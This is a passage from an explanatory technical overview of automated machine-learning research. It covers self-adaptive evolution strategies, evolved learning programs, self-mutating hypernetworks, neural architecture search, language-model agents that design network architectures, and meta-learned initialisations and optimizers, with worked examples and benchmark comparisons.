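| A | −0.69 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 11.56 |
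| B | 0.69 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.56 |
| C | −0.69 | 0.25 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 21.16 |
| D | 0.69 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 40.96 |

Child B has the lowest loss, so it becomes the next parent. The program selected B only for its loss, but B also passes on its mutation size, which is twice its parent's. The two children with large mutation sizes had a higher average loss than the others (21.76 against 16.36). But only the best child reproduces, and while the target is far away, the best child tends to be one that took a large step.

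Close to the target, the advantage reverses. From w = 2.9, where the loss is 0.04, the same two random numbers give losses of 4.84 and 6.76 with a size of 1.0, and 0.0016 and 0.19 with a size of 0.1. The small size now produces the best child and spreads. This works only because the program changes the size before it changes the weights. In the reverse order, a child's score would depend on its parent's size instead of its own.

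Other strategies set the mutation size, σ, with a fixed formula. *Large Language Models for Tuning Evolution Strategies* (2024) describes the one-fifth rule, which multiplies σ by exp(0.8τ) after a successful mutation and by exp(−0.2τ) after a failed one. One success cancels four failures, so σ stays level when a fifth of mutations succeed. CMA-ES, which *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) calls the most popular evolution strategy, increases σ when recent steps have moved the search further than random steps would.

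Self-adaptation is a limited form of evolution evolving itself. The mutation size can change, but τ, the formula and the method of selection cannot.

### Evolving a whole learning program

Researchers began evolving learning rules in the early 1990s. In 1991 David Chalmers evolved the coefficients of a formula for changing weights, and in 1994 Bengio and colleagues evolved the formula itself for a network of four neurons. Both took a neural network as given, whereas *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs.

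Each program has three parts. *Setup* prepares the memory, *Predict* turns an input into an answer, and *Learn* uses the correct answer to change the memory. The search built these parts from a set of 65 operations, all from high-school mathematics, such as adding numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The set did not include calculus, so the search had to construct any gradient it used from these operations.

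In each round, the search removes the oldest program, picks ten others at random and copies the best of them. It then usually mutates the copy by adding or deleting an instruction, replacing all the instructions in one part, or changing a single detail, such as a constant.

Good programs are very rare in this space. Even for linear regression, with only the necessary operations allowed, only about one in 10 million random programs did better than a hand-designed one. Evolution was five times more efficient than random search on that task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

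The best-known result is the rediscovery of backpropagation. Real and colleagues generated data with hidden two-layer networks and used evolution to search for programs that could reproduce it. When there was only one hidden network to copy, evolution wrote that network's weights directly into the program. With up to 100 networks, each needed different weights, so this no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by gradient descent. Real and colleagues did make the search easier by allowing only operations that appear in such a network and fixing the length of each part of the program in advance.

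Real and colleagues removed those restrictions for the main experiment, which ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. The programs had to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs. After 20 searches, 13 of the resulting programs beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of objects not used in the search. The best one scored 84.06% on the final test images, against 82.22% for the neural network and 77.65% for a linear model. They tuned the neural network and the linear model with as much computing power as they spent finding and tuning the evolved program.

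The winning program used several techniques that people had already invented. It added up its weights over the course of training, multiplied parts of the input together and scaled every gradient to the same length. When Real and colleagues removed each of these techniques, accuracy fell by 4.11, 1.46 and 1.20 points respectively.

Some evolved programs calculated their learning rate from an unrelated quantity that happened to have the right value on the small search tasks. This gave the wrong rate on full-size images, so Real and colleagues had to find and rewrite those lines by hand. The search space also had no loops and no way to express convolution, a standard operation for images, so 84% was far below what the best human designs could achieve in 2020.

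### Searching only for the update rule

A narrower search takes much less compute. In *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, Finkelstein and Brum (2026) kept the network and its gradients and evolved only the formula that gives each new weight. They built the formulas from parts of standard optimizers, including the gradient, its running average and the previous weight. About 10⁶⁵ formulas are possible at the complexity they allowed. Unlike the search that produced the optimizer Lion, theirs did not start from complete existing optimizers.

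Three small networks were each trained on ten mathematical functions, for 30 combinations in all. In 25 of them, the search found a rule with a lower error than the best of eight tuned standard rules, and the total error across those 25 was 44.47% lower. Four of the five failures were among the largest network's ten functions. In one of these cases, the best new rule had more than twice the error of the best standard one.

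The 25 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. Every run lasted only ten passes through the data, which favours rules that make fast early progress. Finkelstein and Brum tried Adam, the most widely used of the standard rules, only at learning rates up to 0.0001, a tenth of its usual default, and it was not the best standard rule in any of the 30 cases. They also searched separately for each combination and scored the rules on the same task used to select them. A recurring pattern among the best rules is a constant times the average gradient, plus another constant. If that is the whole rule, it doesn't use the previous weight, so its constants would have to suit the particular task. Finkelstein and Brum call the study preliminary and say the rules need testing on larger networks and longer runs.

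### Networks that produce their own mutated offspring

In both of these searches, an outside program made every mutation, and the finished rule did not change itself. In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025), the network generates its own mutations. It is a hypernetwork, which is a network that generates weights for another network. This type, a graph hypernetwork, takes a diagram of the other network's parts and connections as input and produces weights for each part. It has one output for a policy network, which controls an agent in a task, and another for changes to the hypernetwork itself.

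A parent produces a child in five steps:

- The surrounding program makes an exact copy of the parent.
- The parent reads the diagram of its own structure and calculates, for each part, how widely its random changes should vary.
- It draws random numbers with that spread and passes them through a fixed layer, which expands them into one proposed change for every adjustable weight.
- It multiplies the changes by a mutation rate between 0 and 1, which it also calculates for each part.
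- The program adds a little constant noise to the changes and then adds them to the copy.

For example, if the proposed change to a weight of 1.2 is 0.08 and the mutation rate is 0.5, the child's weight is 1.24, apart from the noise. At a rate of 0.01, it would be 1.2008.

The last layer has to stay fixed because it has more weights than outputs, so it could not generate a change for each of its own weights. For example, a layer with 10 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 10,000 weights. A larger layer would have even more weights to change.

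Mutation rates are heritable because they come from the hypernetwork's own weights. A child inherits those weights with some changes, so it may mutate its own children more or less than its parent did. In the two tasks with sudden changes, the network calculates five rates for each part and uses the highest, so mutation nearly stops only when all five fall and restarts when any one rises. Because of the constant noise, even a lineage with rates of zero can change again.

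Pedersen and colleagues tested this on three simulated control tasks. CartPole-Switch, a pole-balancing task, reverses the controls after 600 generations, so that "left" moves the cart right, and restores them after 1,000. LunarLander-Switch reorders the controls of a small spacecraft at the same points. In Ant-v5, a four-legged robot learns to walk, and the task does not change.

| Task | Population | Runs | Result | Baselines |
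|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-Switch | 30 | 10 | Perfect score of 500 regained after both switches in every run | Five; none recovered consistently |
| LunarLander-Switch | 300 | 3 | High scores regained quickly after both switches | None |
| Ant-v5 | 150 | Several | Above 2,000 after 1,000 generations; the maximum is about 4,000 | None |

The CartPole result is the strongest. The baselines included CMA-ES, the evolution strategy OpenES and a genetic algorithm. OpenES appeared to recover after the second switch, but it had never adapted to the first, so its original solution became correct again. The other two baselines, SAMR and GESMR, also adapted their mutation rates. SAMR gives every candidate its own heritable rate, much like the worked example above, and GESMR kept far more variation in its population than any other method. Neither heritable rates nor high variation was enough by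 itself.

It is less clear that self-generated mutation caused the new system's advantage. All the baselines evolved the policy's weights directly, while the new system evolved a generator of weights, as HyperNEAT does. A generator may be able to reverse a controller with one coordinated change, while direct evolution needs many separate changes. Pedersen and colleagues did not test a hypernetwork mutated by an outside program, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage came from self-generated mutation or from evolving a generator. A population of 30 is also small for OpenES, which originally used up to 1,440 candidates.

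Changes in how much members of the population differed suggest that the system controls its own search. This variation peaked soon after each switch. In Ant-v5, robots often got stuck at a score of about 1,000, which they could earn by standing still. Whenever a run got past this point, variation fell sharply, so the search concentrated on the new solution. Scores were still rising when the runs ended.

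### What selection still does from outside

The network generates its own mutations, so a lineage can change how it varies, but it cannot change the criteria for success. The surrounding program runs the task, ranks the scores, keeps the top third of the population and gives each survivor two children. Pedersen and colleagues chose the architectures, the limits on how far weights can move and the amount of constant noise.

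The constant noise in Pedersen and colleagues' system may matter more than it seems, because it prevents evolution from freezing completely. People added this noise, and the network cannot remove it. By contrast, a language model that controls its own mutation rate can lower it to zero, which stops evolution. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to lower mutation rates even where higher ones would help later. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied small language models that produce their own offspring. When the models' weights served as the genome and the models supplied the program that mutated them, Hintze found that a lineage "melts down, freezes, or adapts a little and stalls".

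Self-generated mutation has not yet worked on anything much larger than these control tasks. Evolution has been used on language models with billions of weights, but people chose the mutation sizes. When language models propose changes to programs, developers still set mutation rates and population sizes by hand for each problem, according to *AdaEvolve* (2026), which tries to automate those choices. Pedersen and colleagues' design would be difficult to scale up because the hypernetwork grows quickly with the network it generates, and calculating a mutation takes much more computation than drawing a random number. They suggest replacing another of the hypernetwork's large layers with a fixed random one, which would make it smaller but let less of it evolve.

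## How does neural architecture search work, and where does it stand?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of a network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, what each layer does and how the layers connect. NEAT did this for small networks by evolving their connections, but NAS often deals with networks that take hours or days to train. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) describes NAS as optimization on two levels. An outer loop picks an architecture, an inner loop trains its weights, and the trained network's performance guides the next pick.

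Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIR*, divide NAS into three parts:

- The search space is the set of architectures that the search can reach.
- The search strategy decides which architecture to try next.
- Performance estimation judges how good a candidate is, preferably without training it in full.

### Counting a search space

A building block might have six connections, each carrying one of five operations: a large filter, a small filter, an average over neighbouring values, a copy of the input, or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible blocks. If each takes an hour to train, trying them all on one GPU takes about 21 months. In 2020, Dong and Yang released NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark with a search space of this size. They trained every network in it and published the scores, so other researchers can test a search strategy by looking up results.

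Each network in the benchmark repeats its block 15 times. If every copy could be different, there would be about 10⁶³ possible networks. Many searches therefore look for one good block and repeat it. This makes the search manageable, but it means people choose most of the structure before the search begins.

The simplest way to reduce the compute needed for performance estimation is to train candidates for less time, on less data or at a smaller size. The estimates should rank the candidates correctly, but they do not have to match the final accuracies. Short training can get the ranking wrong because it favours networks that learn quickly at first and then stall.

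### Reinforcement learning and evolution

The modern form of NAS began with Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Their search strategy was itself a neural network, called the controller, which learned to design other networks:

- The controller writes an architecture as a sequence of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer.
- The surrounding program builds that network and trains it.
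- The network's accuracy on validation data, which it did not train on, becomes the controller's reward.
- Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller's weights to make choices that led to high accuracy more likely.

For example, the controller might be equally likely to choose a small or a large filter. It chooses a small one, and the network reaches 90% accuracy, above the recent average of 85%. The update therefore raises the probability of choosing a small filter, perhaps from 50% to 55%. The network may have done well for other reasons, so the controller needs results from many trained networks to learn which choices matter.

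This made the method extremely compute-intensive. Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 269,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023). The resulting networks were competitive on standard image and language tests, and the media attention helped revive the field. The controller improved during the search, but the search never used the architectures it found to improve the controller's own structure.

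Regularized evolution, which Esteban Real and colleagues introduced before AutoML-Zero, replaces the controller with a population of architectures. Each mutation changes one operation or connection. As in AutoML-Zero, the search always removes the oldest candidate, whatever its score. A network that scored well by luck therefore eventually disappears, and its design survives only if its offspring also score well after their own training.

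### Sharing weights between candidates

Both methods train each candidate separately and then discard its weights. In 2018, a method called ENAS avoided most of this work by giving all candidates a shared set of weights. In the space with six connections and five operations, one large network can hold all 30 combinations of connection and operation. Each of the 15,625 candidates is a part of this network and uses its weights, so training one candidate also trains parts of thousands of others.

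Weight sharing and related methods greatly reduced the computation a search needs. Dong and Yang's 2019 paper, *Searching for a Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, described a search that used roughly 1/67,000 of the GPU time of Zoph and Le's. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the newer method searched only for a repeated block, and the finished network still needed full training. The drawback of weight sharing is that the same filter has to work in thousands of different networks, so a candidate's score with shared weights may not show how well it would perform with its own.

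### DARTS: search by gradient descent

An architecture is a set of separate choices, so there is normally no slope for gradient descent to follow. DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang introduced in 2018, gets around this by using all the operations at once. Each connection returns a weighted mixture of their outputs:

output = Σ pᵢ · oᵢ(x), where pᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σ exp(αⱼ)

Here oᵢ(x) is the output of operation i for the input x, and αᵢ is that operation's score. The softmax function, which attention also uses, converts the scores into pᵢ, operation i's share of the mixture. A small change in a score causes a small change in the output, so gradient descent can adjust the scores.

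DARTS has a two-level objective:

choose α to minimize L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α)

The inner loop trains the weights, w, on the training data, and the outer loop adjusts the architecture scores, α, on the validation data. Using separate data makes the search less likely to choose operations that only help the network memorize its training examples. Training the weights fully after every change to α would be far too slow, so DARTS alternates between one step for the weights and one for the scores.

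A single connection shows how this works and how it can fail. The input is 2 and the correct output is 6. One operation multiplies the input by 4, producing 8, and the other copies it, producing 2.

- Both scores start at 0, which gives each operation half of the mixture. The output is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and the squared error is 1.
- The slopes of the error with respect to the two scores are −3 and 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores become 0.3 and −0.3.
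- The proportions are now about 65% and 35%. The output rises to 5.87 and the error falls to about 0.016.
- The search settles at two thirds and one third, where the output is exactly 6.

The final network can keep only one operation per connection, so DARTS keeps the one with the larger share. Multiplying by 4 alone gives 8, so the squared error rises from 0 to 4. DARTS then retrains the final network's weights, which may reduce some of this error, but it chose the operation for its performance when mixed with operations that have since been removed.

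### Why random search came so close

Random search is the obvious baseline for any of these methods. It draws architectures at random from the space, trains them and keeps the best. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar argued that NAS researchers had not compared their methods with random search carefully enough, and found that it was competitive with leading methods. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists results that show the same pattern on the three tests in NAS-Bench-201, which involve classifying small images into 10, 100 and 120 categories.

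| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, designed by people | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Random search, 500 networks | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 networks | 93.85% | 71.71% | 45.24% |
| Regularized evolution, 500 networks | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| ENAS | 53.89% | 13.96% | 14.84% |
| DARTS | 54.30% | 15.61% | 16.32% |
| DrNAS, a later version of DARTS | 94.36% | 73.51% | 46.34% |
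| Best network in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

Regularized evolution beat random search by less than one percentage point on every test, partly because random search is very likely to find a good network. If it draws 500 networks, the chance that at least one is among the best 1% is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A better strategy can then gain at most the difference between that network and the best one. There was also little to gain on CIFAR-10, where the best network in the search space beats the hand-designed ResNet by only 0.4 points.

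The designers of the search space had therefore already done much of the work of finding a good network, by choosing operations known to perform well and arranging them so that most combinations would produce a reasonable one. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) supports this explanation with compiled results on seven less familiar tasks. In the space designed for DARTS, random search did better than DrNAS on five of the seven. Compared with PC-DARTS, another improved version of DARTS, it did better on three, worse on three and equally well on one.

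Supporters of NAS have two good replies. First, better search strategies exist. The original DARTS did very badly on NAS-Bench-201, but DrNAS found a network almost as good as the best on two of the three tests. Second, random search fails in wider spaces, where good networks are rare. One example is einspace, a space of networks built from basic operations using a grammar. On CIFARTile, where the task is to count the different kinds of object in four tiled photographs, random search had an error of 69.10% after 1,000 networks, while regularized evolution reached 37.24% after only 500.

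However, that evolutionary search started from a mix of human-designed networks. When evolution started from scratch in einspace, it beat random search on only three of the seven tasks. The search still depended on human knowledge for its starting point, even though designing the wider space took less of it.

### AgentNAS: a language model builds the space

AgentNAS, which Jeong and colleagues released in July 2026, uses a language model to supply both the starting point and the search space. It has three phases:

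- **Design a seed.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 studies the data, proposes up to eight architectures at a time with settings for training them, and revises its ideas after seeing the results. Each candidate gets 30% of its planned training, with a limit of one hour. After at most 160 candidates, the program fully trains the best eight and keeps the one with the best validation score.
- **Build a space around it.** The model turns the seed into a template with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Some slots replace a whole stage of the network, while others can add an operation between stages or change the learning rate.
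- **Search the space.** Regularized evolution tries up to 160 combinations of these alternatives.

Even this bounded space can hold about 10¹⁸ networks. Jeong and colleagues first tried giving every operation its own slot, but that allowed up to 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to search.

AgentNAS was tested on 17 tasks, including image classification, protein structure and heart rhythms. For seven of these, the prompts hid the task's subject, which made it harder for the language model to recall a published solution. AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of the 17 tasks. The language model's seed architecture had already done so on 10, so conventional search added only one, the heart rhythm task.

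The search helped most on Spherical, a task with photographs distorted as if projected onto a sphere, where error fell from 45.08% to 38.71%. Like all the main results, this came from a single run. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks ten times, the average gains were much smaller.

| Task (error) | Single run: seed, then after search | Average of ten: seed, then after search | Best published |
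|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 45.08% → 38.71% | 47.42% → 45.21% | 48.23% |
| CIFARTile | 11.20% → 8.48% | 10.34% → 9.09% | 7.72% |
| Chesseract (chess results) | 33.84% → 31.39% | 36.59% → 34.59% | 31.17% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 8.35% → 8.04% | 8.10% → 8.21% | 6.37% |
| Language (word origins) | 0.85% → 0.49% | 1.64% → 2.10% | 2.08% |
| Darcy Flow (fluid flow) | 0.5% → 0.6% | 0.57% → 0.66% | 0.8% |

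The search gave a statistically significant improvement on the first three tasks and made the average slightly worse on the others. On Spherical, a typical gain is about 2 points, not 6. On Language, the single run easily beat the best published result, but the average narrowly missed it. The count of 11 wins is therefore somewhat uncertain.

### What AgentNAS's gains came from

In one ablation, a test that removes or replaces part of a system, Jeong and colleagues replaced the language model's seed with a standard network and ran the other two phases as usual. Error on Spherical was 53.51%, compared with 45.08% for the model's seed alone after the same number of trials. But 53.51% was still much better than the 66.37% that evolution in einspace reached from the same standard network with 500 trials. Both the seed and the space that the model built were therefore useful.

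The AgentNAS experiments also tested whether better training settings explained the results. When the model could adjust only the settings for its first architecture, error on Spherical fell from 77.32% to 68.41%. When it could also change the architecture, error fell to 45.08%. But the settings mattered more in the comparison with einspace. AgentNAS's final network beat einspace's by about 28 points on Spherical with its own settings, but by less than 8 with einspace's.

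Random search was again competitive. In the spaces that the language model built, random search and regularized evolution each won on three of the six tasks. Random search also did far better there than in einspace, with an error of 11.28% on CIFARTile after 160 trials, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 trials in einspace. A language model can now do much of the design work that made hand-built spaces so effective.

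Language models do not always write good alternatives. On Darcy Flow, Claude Sonnet's alternatives all kept the most important part of the seed unchanged, so the search had nothing useful to choose. Qwen3.6, a smaller model, designed good seeds but wrote some defective alternatives, and the search raised the error on Language from 2.44% to 52.88%. The search can pick a worse network because it selects by validation score, which does not always predict test performance.

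AgentNAS is affordable but not especially fast. Its 17 main runs cost $988 in total, including $220 for the language model. On CIFAR-100 it used 285 GPU-hours, while GAEA, a weight-sharing method, used 9.5 on a different type of GPU. AgentNAS had a lower error, 15.50% against 24.02%.

### How much should the language model decide?

Yoshimura and colleagues at Sony give the language model a smaller role. Their system, LLMasTool, represents a network as a tree of parts and collects about 1,400 reusable parts from public code. An ordinary algorithm chooses the kind of change, such as swapping or inserting a part, and usually narrows down where to make it. The language model then fills in the remaining details.

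In one set of experiments, each version of the system produced 100 networks, trained them for one pass through the data and kept the best. The starting network had an accuracy of 24.21%. This rose to 28.62% when the language model rewrote the code freely, and to 33.44% when it was prompted for changes to the tree instead. The full system, in which the algorithm made most of the decisions and learned which kinds of change tended to work, reached 40.78%. Without the collected parts, the full system reached 33.21%.

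LLMasTool also shows how much the old search space had limited the results. It kept NAS-Bench-201's training rules and size limits but dropped its fixed set of blocks. After trying 100 networks, it reached 95.08%, 76.52% and 50.43% on the three tests, all higher than the scores of the best network in the original space.

These experiments used a small language model, Qwen3-8B. Restricting edits has helped larger models too, though a stronger model might do better with more freedom. In *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 could change either a network's operations or the way they connect in each edit, but not both. On 30 tasks in which networks learn to carry out standard algorithms, the resulting designs averaged 83.91% accuracy, compared with 80.89% for an earlier method with free-form edits.

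One reason for these restrictions is that language models often misjudge how a change will affect the rest of a network. Liu, Zhou and colleagues wrote 120 questions about how parts of a network depend on each other. The model they tested averaged 0.41 out of 1 when it saw only the code, and 0.50 when it also received GraphIR, an automatically generated map of the network.

In all these systems, the language model's own weights stay fixed. *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) instead trained a model on its own successful designs over 22 cycles. The average accuracy of its image networks after one pass through the data rose from 28.1% to 51.0% by cycle 18, then levelled off, so improvements helped produce further improvements only for a while. The share of designs that ran at all fell slightly, from 44.0% at the start to 41.8% at the end. Khalid and colleagues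 did not train the networks fully, so it is unclear whether the final designs were better or only learned faster.

### An agent that researched one architecture for ten weeks

Language models can also take over the whole process, from proposing a change to interpreting the result. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) describes a case study in which one agent was given an unusual type of image network to improve. The agent worked for about ten weeks, used 2,400 GPU-hours and tested roughly 100 ideas, one at a time. It kept each change that improved the score and reversed the rest.

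Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change accounted for 79.5% of that gain by adding a feedforward block, a standard part of transformers that the starting network lacked. Progress soon slowed. In the last 29 experiments of the first phase, only six changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, 18 further experiments raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%.

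Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this stagnation to the rule for keeping changes. If every change must improve the score immediately, the agent cannot accept a temporary loss to reach a better design. But the agent was also more cautious than the rules required. After a bold idea failed, it returned to small changes, and it sometimes wrote that it should try something fundamentally different, then proposed another variation on the same design.

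The agent was also less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions by people. In one, they gave the agent access to research papers and more freedom to change code, after which the share of ideas that involved new code rose from 5% to 76%. Later they suggested five directions for the final phase, and the agent tried versions of all five. One run on one problem cannot show how agents behave in general, but this one shows that people can still make a large difference by noticing when an agent is stuck.

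### ASI-Arch and the "AlphaGo moment"

The boldest claims for automated architecture research came in July 2025 with ASI-Arch, a system of several language-model agents. The paper was first called *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that defeated a Go champion. The revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the central claim that ASI-Arch discovered 105 "state-of-the-art" architectures in 1,773 experiments.

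ASI-Arch tries to improve DeltaNet, the language-model layer that writes fast weights with the delta rule. One agent proposes a design and writes its code, another trains and tests it, and a third analyses the result for use in later proposals. The agents can also consult about 150 notes on ideas from published papers. The experiments started with models of 20 million weights, and Xu and colleagues retested about 150 promising designs at 340 million. Of these, 105 passed. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, describes the 105 more modestly as architectures that beat the DeltaNet baseline.

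Xu and colleagues then trained five of the designs with 1.3 billion weights each. The best averaged 52.01% across 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, another human-designed model. They correctly describe its improvement over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but it is still less than one percentage point.

A difference this small could easily be noise. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet, the successor to DeltaNet that Qwen3.5 now uses, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet. Most of that gap came from one reading test, on which the models' scores varied by nine points.

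At this size, the new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so the comparison did not account for the extra training time. With equal time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text and might have closed the gap.

Xu and colleagues also emphasize that the number of successful designs grew almost in a straight line as ASI-Arch ran more experiments. They take this as evidence that more computing power reliably produces more breakthroughs. But every design had to beat the same baseline, so the straight line shows only that the success rate stayed about the same. Random sampling with a constant success rate would produce a similar line. If each discovery had made the next one easier, the line would have curved upward.

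Few of the ideas were new. A language model classified the source of each design's components and attributed 10.1% of them to original ideas across all experiments, but only 6.6% in the 105 successful designs. It attributed the rest to published papers or earlier experiments. Xu and colleagues regard this reliance on existing ideas as sensible in such a specialized field, and it resembles how people often make progress, but it fits poorly with the comparison to AlphaGo.

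ASI-Arch did produce some useful knowledge. When it applied general lessons from its successful designs to GLA, a different type of linear attention, average accuracy rose by 2.05 points. The gains were smaller on Mamba2 (0.35 points) and a third type (0.14 points). ASI-Arch also produced working designs in 37.4% of its attempts, compared with 8.3% for a general-purpose evolutionary system using the same language model.

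### A stronger result from October 2026

A more recent project avoids some of these problems. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received a profile in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes, but all the agents could see one another's results. A formula determined which agent would propose the next experiment, favouring those with recent successes but also giving chances to those that had made fewer attempts.

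The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer human-designed architecture. Every model received the same amount of computation, so architectures that used more computation per token were trained on less text. The program also rejected designs whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's.

After 80 rounds, the best design was Context-First DeltaNet. It supplements the usual memory matrix with a second memory, a list of numbers that contributes the same information to every query. When the combined prediction is wrong, the list changes first, and the matrix then corrects the remaining error. One agent introduced the list, two others refined it, and a fourth switched to updating the list first after an experiment that updated the matrix first made some scores worse.

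| Models with 1.3 billion weights | Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 16.27 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 53.73% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding marked items in long texts | 54.99% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieving facts from real texts | 33.17% | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The new design was best in every category when scaled to almost nine times the size used in the search. But the gains were small, and some shrank as the models grew. Its lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 at finding marked items fell from 4 points at 150 million weights to 0.4 at 1.3 billion.

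The organization of the team seems to have mattered. Liu, An and colleagues combined the improvements in language modelling, reasoning and retrieval into one score, on which the full team's best design earned 1.04. The best score was 0.54 without the different backgrounds, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 when the agents simply took turns. The team without different backgrounds found its best design in round 22, while the full team found its best in round 68. Each version ran only once, so luck may explain some of these differences.

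### Products and frontier models

NAS has been useful in products for years, especially where a network has to be small and fast. Google used it to help design MobileNetV3, a family of image networks for phones, and EfficientNet, which became a common choice for image recognition. Devices have different speed and memory limits, and an automated search can look for a good compromise for each one. Software libraries now include some of these designs as standard, so newer searches can build on them. Yoshimura and colleagues started several of their experiments from MobileNetV3.

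Architecture search is also used on large language models, mainly to make existing models more efficient. In 2024, Nvidia used a search method called Puzzle to turn a Llama model with 70 billion weights into one with 51 billion. Puzzle trains more efficient alternatives to the layers of a finished model, then searches for a combination that fits given limits on speed and memory. The smaller model ran about twice as fast with little loss of accuracy. Puzzle simplified a design that people had already made and did not invent a new kind of layer.

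No public evidence shows that an automated search designed the basic architecture of a frontier language model. The companies that make the strongest models publish few details, so they may use such methods privately. Human researchers designed the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, an open model. The designs from ASI-Arch and the GPT-6 Astra team have shown small gains in models with 1.3 billion weights, but a developer would need evidence from much larger models before relying on them.

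None of the systems that ran these searches adopted an architecture it had found. GPT-6 Astra helped design Context-First DeltaNet but stayed the same itself, so the discovery did not make the agents better at finding the next architecture.

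## How do machines learn better optimizers?

Architecture search changes a network's structure but usually keeps an optimizer designed by people. An outer loop can also improve how the network learns. A modest approach keeps gradient descent and searches for starting weights that let the network learn quickly. A more ambitious approach replaces the update formula with a small neural network.

### MAML: learning where to start

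Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known way to learn starting weights. Their method, MAML, trains on many related tasks that each have only a few examples. From the current starting weights, θ, it takes a gradient step on each task, then measures the loss on new examples from that task. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights to lower this second loss:

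θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), then θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i, θ′ᵢ is the adapted weights, and α and β are the inner and outer learning rates.

For example, a model might have one weight, θ, and two tasks, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 3)². θ starts at 0, and the inner learning rate is 0.5.

- The slopes at 0 are −1 and −3, so one step gives adapted weights of 0.5 and 1.5.
- The slopes at those adapted weights are −0.5 and −1.5.
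- Raising the starting weight by 1 raises each adapted weight by only 0.5, because the inner step removes half of any error. With respect to the starting weight, the slopes are therefore −0.25 and −0.75.
- Their average, −0.5, is the meta-gradient, the slope that the outer loop follows. With an outer rate of 1, the starting weight moves from 0 to 0.5.

Repeating this brings the starting weight to 2, halfway between the best weights for the two tasks. Ordinary training on both tasks at once would also reach 2. The two methods differ when some tasks are easier to correct than others. If the second loss is (θ − 3)² instead, one inner step reaches 3 from any starting weight, so only the first task affects MAML's choice, and it starts at 1. Ordinary training would settle at about 2.33, which leaves an error on the first task after one step.

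Calculating the meta-gradient exactly means differentiating through a gradient step, which takes extra computation. Finn and colleagues also tried leaving out this differentiation, which in the example would give a meta-gradient of −1 instead of −0.5. This made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. With one labelled photograph for each of five new kinds of object, the shortcut reached 48.07% and the full method 48.70%, while an ordinary fine-tuning baseline reached 28.86%. The shortcut also made the network's calculations about a third faster.

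### Replacing the update formula

MAML still relies on gradient descent for every weight change. A learned optimizer replaces gradient descent's fixed formula with one whose parameters are trained. Researchers have also used outer loops to discover rules for reinforcement learning, but a learned optimizer only turns gradients into weight changes.

Adam, the standard hand-designed optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large and small gradients change at similar rates. AdamW, a popular version, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

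A learned optimizer can use the same information in other ways. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe a common design that takes 39 numbers for each weight. They include the weight itself, its gradient, averages of the gradient over shorter and longer periods, averages for its row and column in the weight matrix, and the number of steps so far. A network with only 197 weights of its own turns these into two outputs, d and m, and the update is:

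new weight = old weight − 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · m)

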